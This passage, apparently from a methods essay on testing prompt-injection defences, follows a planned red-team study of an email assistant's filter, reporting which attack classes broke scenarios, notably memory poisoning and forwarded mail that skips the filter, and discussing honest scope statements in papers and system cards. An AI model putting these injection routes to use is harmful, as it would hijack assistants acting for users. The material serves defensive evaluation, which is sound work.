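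The researchers rank the six remaining classes by the harm they could do and the chance that the filter will miss them. They then give each class a first trial of 15 hours and 20 attempts per scenario. For the wording trial they use AutoPI, the automated attacker from Damianakis and Psounis, who published its code and designed it to need only a small adapter for a new benchmark. Obfuscation has its own trial, so they take four forms from each of the other five wording classes.

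| Rank | Class | Why the filter might fail | Scenarios broken in first trial, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes to memory | A request to remember a preference looks harmless, and the filter doesn't check stored notes | 7 |
| 2 | Changes to content related to the user's task | An instruction to report a different total reads much like the invoice around it | 3 |
| 3 | Attacks split over two emails | The filter checks each email alone | 2 |
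| 4 | Unfamiliar wording | The filter may have learned only common phrases | 3 |
| 5 | Obfuscation | The assistant may understand a code or language that the filter doesn't | 1 |
| 6 | Text optimised against the filter | The attacker has a copy of the filter | 0 |

The optimised texts broke only one scenario with the filter off, so the trial was too weak to test the filter, and the zero in the last row is not evidence that it works.

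Memory attacks seemed the most worrying before the trial and were the most successful in it, so the researchers give them the most adaptive work. The rest goes to content related to the user's task. Unfamiliar wording broke as many scenarios as task-related content did, but it gets no adaptive work of its own because the adaptive attacks in the other two classes will vary their wording anyway.

### Hours, runs and a shorter study

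Two people working 40 hours a week for eight weeks have 640 hours. The table shows how they use that time and what they would do if they had only four weeks.

| Work | Hours in eight weeks | Runs in eight weeks | Hours in four weeks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, attacker's powers and list of classes | 40 | 0 | 30 | Mistakes here affect everything else |
| Test set-up | 120 | 1,000 | 100 | The scenarios need automatic checks, a memory and a version without the filter |
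| First trials of six classes | 90 | 8,400 | 60 | A quick success is as valid as a slow one |
| Checks on merged classes | 30 | 1,200 | 10 | A wrong merger would hide a whole class |
| Adaptive attacks on memory | 140 | 18,000 | 60 | The defence looks weakest here, and one success can affect many later sessions |
| Adaptive attacks on related content | 80 | 6,000 | 0 | Wrong payment details could be costly |
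| Reserve | 60 | 4,400 | 20 | The list of classes may be incomplete |
| Repeated tests and writing | 80 | 1,000 | 40 | Readers need results for every scenario |
| Total | 640 | 40,000 | 320 | |

Set-up takes long mainly because of memory attacks. Chang and colleagues note that memory attacks, conditional attacks and multi-part attacks typically require changes to the benchmark or the agent's environment. Each attempt at a memory attack also needs two runs, one to plant the rule and one to trigger it, so 150 attempts on each of 60 scenarios take 18,000 runs.

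Halving the study's time would cut the adaptive work from 220 hours to 60, because set-up takes almost as long for a short study as for a long one. The researchers would keep all six first trials but shorten them. They would run adaptive attacks only against memory, and the final claim would have to describe everything else as lightly tested. They could save more time by leaving memory out, but then they could claim nothing about later sessions, where this assistant differs most from a simpler one.

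### The results and the unlisted class

By the end of the adaptive work, attacks on memory have broken 18 scenarios and attacks on related content have broken five. Six scenarios have fallen to at least one of the five classes that act within one session, and three of those six also fell to memory attacks. In total, attacks have broken 21 of the 60 scenarios, so the hoped-for claim is false.

The check on conditional attacks retested the 30 scenarios that had withstood the first trials. Neither conditional nor ordinary attacks, with 20 further attempts each, broke any of them. The researchers keep the merger, though a check of this size could miss a rare weakness.

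In week seven, one of the researchers notices that staff often forward outside mail to each other. A forwarded email comes from an inside address, so the filter skips it. The attacker needs only a colleague who passes the message on, not a stolen account. The researchers use the reserve on the 40 scenarios in which a colleague could plausibly do that, with 100 attempts each, and break 23 of them. They had excluded inside mail because they wrongly assumed outsiders couldn't write it.

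### A blanket claim and a precise one

The developers might like to say that the filter protects email assistants against prompt injection. A customer can't tell from this sentence whether the filter covers memory, how many attempts the attackers had, or whether they knew about the filter. The researchers write this instead:

> Version 1.2 of the filter was tested against attackers who could only send email, knew the filter and could practise on their own account. The attackers broke 21 of 60 scenarios with mail sent directly to the user. In 15 of these, only attacks on the assistant's memory succeeded. The testers adapted two classes of attack to the filter, making 170 attempts per scenario on memory and 120 on content related to the user's task. Four other classes had 20 attempts each. The filter does not check forwarded mail, and attacks sent that way broke 23 of 40 scenarios. The assistant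 completed 49 of 60 ordinary tasks with the filter and 54 without it.

Readers could disagree with the choices behind this statement, but they can see what those choices were. The 21 broken scenarios still don't mean that 35% of real attacks would succeed, because the researchers chose the scenarios and gave the attacker favourable conditions.

The figures for ordinary tasks are included because a filter can look secure by deleting too much. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with rewritten attacks, a detector based on the language model DeBERTa and the filter PromptArmor both had an attack success rate of 7.5%, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with the DeBERTa detector and 90% with PromptArmor.

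Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a template for such claims in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety of systems that predict the consequences of their own actions, such as robots and self-driving cars. A claim should include the operating assumptions and version, what the method changes, the measure and test data, and the deepest consequence that the study demonstrated. If a study omits any of these, they mark its claim as incomplete rather than guess at the missing part.

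The last item is easy to overlook in a study of text. An injection might get past the filter, make the assistant plan an email, make it send the email, or leave a rule that is still active a week later. Researchers who count only the injections that get past the filter don't know how many emails the assistant would have sent. For attacks that unfold over time, Wang and colleagues also record how long the effect lasts and whether it survives a refresh of the system's memory.

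### What each omission does to the claim

A list of untested attacks is more useful if it explains why each is missing, because the reason determines what a reader can conclude.

| Class | Why the tests left it out or treated it lightly | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from stolen inside accounts | The threat model excludes it | The claim applies only while inside accounts are secure |
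| Instructions in images | The assistant can't read images | The claim lapses if the developer adds image reading |
| Hidden text | The researchers merged it with visible text | The claim depends on the filter and the assistant receiving the same text |
| Conditional attacks in one session | A check on 30 scenarios found no successes | A rare weakness could remain |
| Text optimised against the filter | The attack hardly worked even without the filter | The study provides no evidence of resistance |
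| Encoded attacks on memory | The researchers ran out of time | The true number of broken scenarios could be higher |

Researchers weaken their claim when they leave out an attack for lack of time, because the attacker in their own threat model could use it. Leaving out an attack that the threat model excludes doesn't weaken the claim for a customer whose circumstances match the model's assumptions. Many papers put both kinds of omission in one paragraph about limitations, where a reader may mistake a lack of time for a security assumption.

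Chang and colleagues' checklist for defence developers would prevent some of this confusion. Developers using it would state where the defence intervenes, which categories and combinations they tested, and which they assumed to be out of scope. They should also give the facts needed to label an attack, such as which sources the system trusts and what information it retains. A customer can use the same categories to describe their own system and look for threats that no available defence is claimed to cover.

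### Scope in papers and system cards

Damianakis and Psounis's paper on AutoPI has one of the clearer scope passages. They explain that AutoPI varies only the wording of an injection, while the benchmark fixes where it appears and what the attacker wants. They exclude programs that optimise individual tokens, and altered images and audio. They also say they didn't attack the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because running four attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget. Readers can therefore see that they shouldn't apply the results to those models.

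They also report the maximum number of attempts for each attacker, which ranged from 30 to 601 per scenario for the adaptive attackers on AgentDojo.

However, the number of attempts doesn't show whether the attacker adapted. If a study tests only a fixed attack against a fixed defence, Wang and colleagues classify the attack as non-adaptive and don't accept the result as support for a claim about attackers who know the defence or can keep trying. They ask researchers who run adaptive tests to specify the defence's configuration, the model version, the query budget and what the attacker could observe.

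Developers publish similar information in the system cards that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success rates by setting, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without the safeguards. On a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

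A general claim based on the coding result would have been badly wrong for the graphical interface. The one-attempt rate would also have been a poor predictor of the 200-attempt rate, because some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others.

The number of scenarios also matters. If the two 200-attempt rates are shares of the same set of scenarios, that set has at least 14. With exactly 14, attackers would have broken 11 without safeguards and eight with them. But a reader who sees only percentages can't tell whether the safeguards protected three scenarios or 300.

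*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% in one attempt and 2.0% within 15 on a benchmark of indirect injections. Muse Spark, the best model from another company, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic replays a fixed set of competition attacks on this benchmark, so by Wang and colleagues' rule the 2.0% can't support a claim about an attacker who adapts to Opus 5. An Anthropic system card covers adaptive attackers separately, in sections on coding, computer use and browser use.

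Precise results can also become blanket claims when other people report them. The card for Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents this as a possible solution to the whole problem, though it does give the number of scenarios. Even if the 129 scenarios had been a random sample of all browser attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, and attackers will look for scenarios the testers missed.

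### Narrowing the scope after the results

The two researchers' defence failed the test they set, and memory attacks alone caused 15 of the 21 failures. If they decided that memory was a separate topic, and that forwarded mail was a fault in the company's settings, they could report six broken scenarios out of 60. The claim they hoped to publish would then hold for single sessions. Every number in the paper would be correct, but readers wouldn't know that the researchers had chosen the scope because it gave a good result.

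Researchers can also narrow the scope without intending to mislead. After a bad result, they might look harder for unrealistic scenarios and find good reasons to remove several. They would be less likely to re-examine the scenarios the defence withstood, although some of those might be just as unrealistic.

The usual remedy is to fix the scope in advance. Similarly, Wang and colleagues recommend that developers declare the acceptance thresholds for a new version of a system before they look at the final results, though they don't present this as an established standard. The two researchers could publish a dated plan in week one with the claim, the attacker's powers, the scenarios, the six classes, the hours for each first trial and the rule for counting a success. They can't include the adaptive attacks, which depend on the results of the trials, but they can say how they will choose which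 classes to pursue.

Such a plan would show readers that memory had been in scope from the beginning. The researchers could still change the plan, but they would have to report and explain the change. They would also find it harder to raise the threshold from six scenarios to 21, or to stop a search early because the defence was doing well.

The plan shouldn't stop them from adding attacks. The forwarded email wasn't in the plan, but it still disproves the claim, because it is a successful attack by an outsider who can only send email. Late additions are a problem mainly when a study compares defences, since a new attack used on only one defence would make the others look better.

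Fixing the scope in advance doesn't make it a good one. If the researchers had learned from an informal test that memory attacks worked, they could have left memory out of the plan in week one, and nobody would have seen a change to the plan. They could also have included memory but put little effort into attacking it. A plan can also leave some decisions open. Tava, for example, set the threshold for a loss of diversity in advance but not when to stop.

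Outsiders can help with the problems that a plan doesn't solve. AISI recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered, and that developers share their reasons for thinking the safeguards sufficient. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such reasoning, a safety case for misuse safeguards. For the email filter, an outside tester could spend a few days trying to break it before seeing the researchers' list of attack classes. A tester who hadn't spent seven weeks thinking of inside mail as safe might have tried a forwarded message on the first day.
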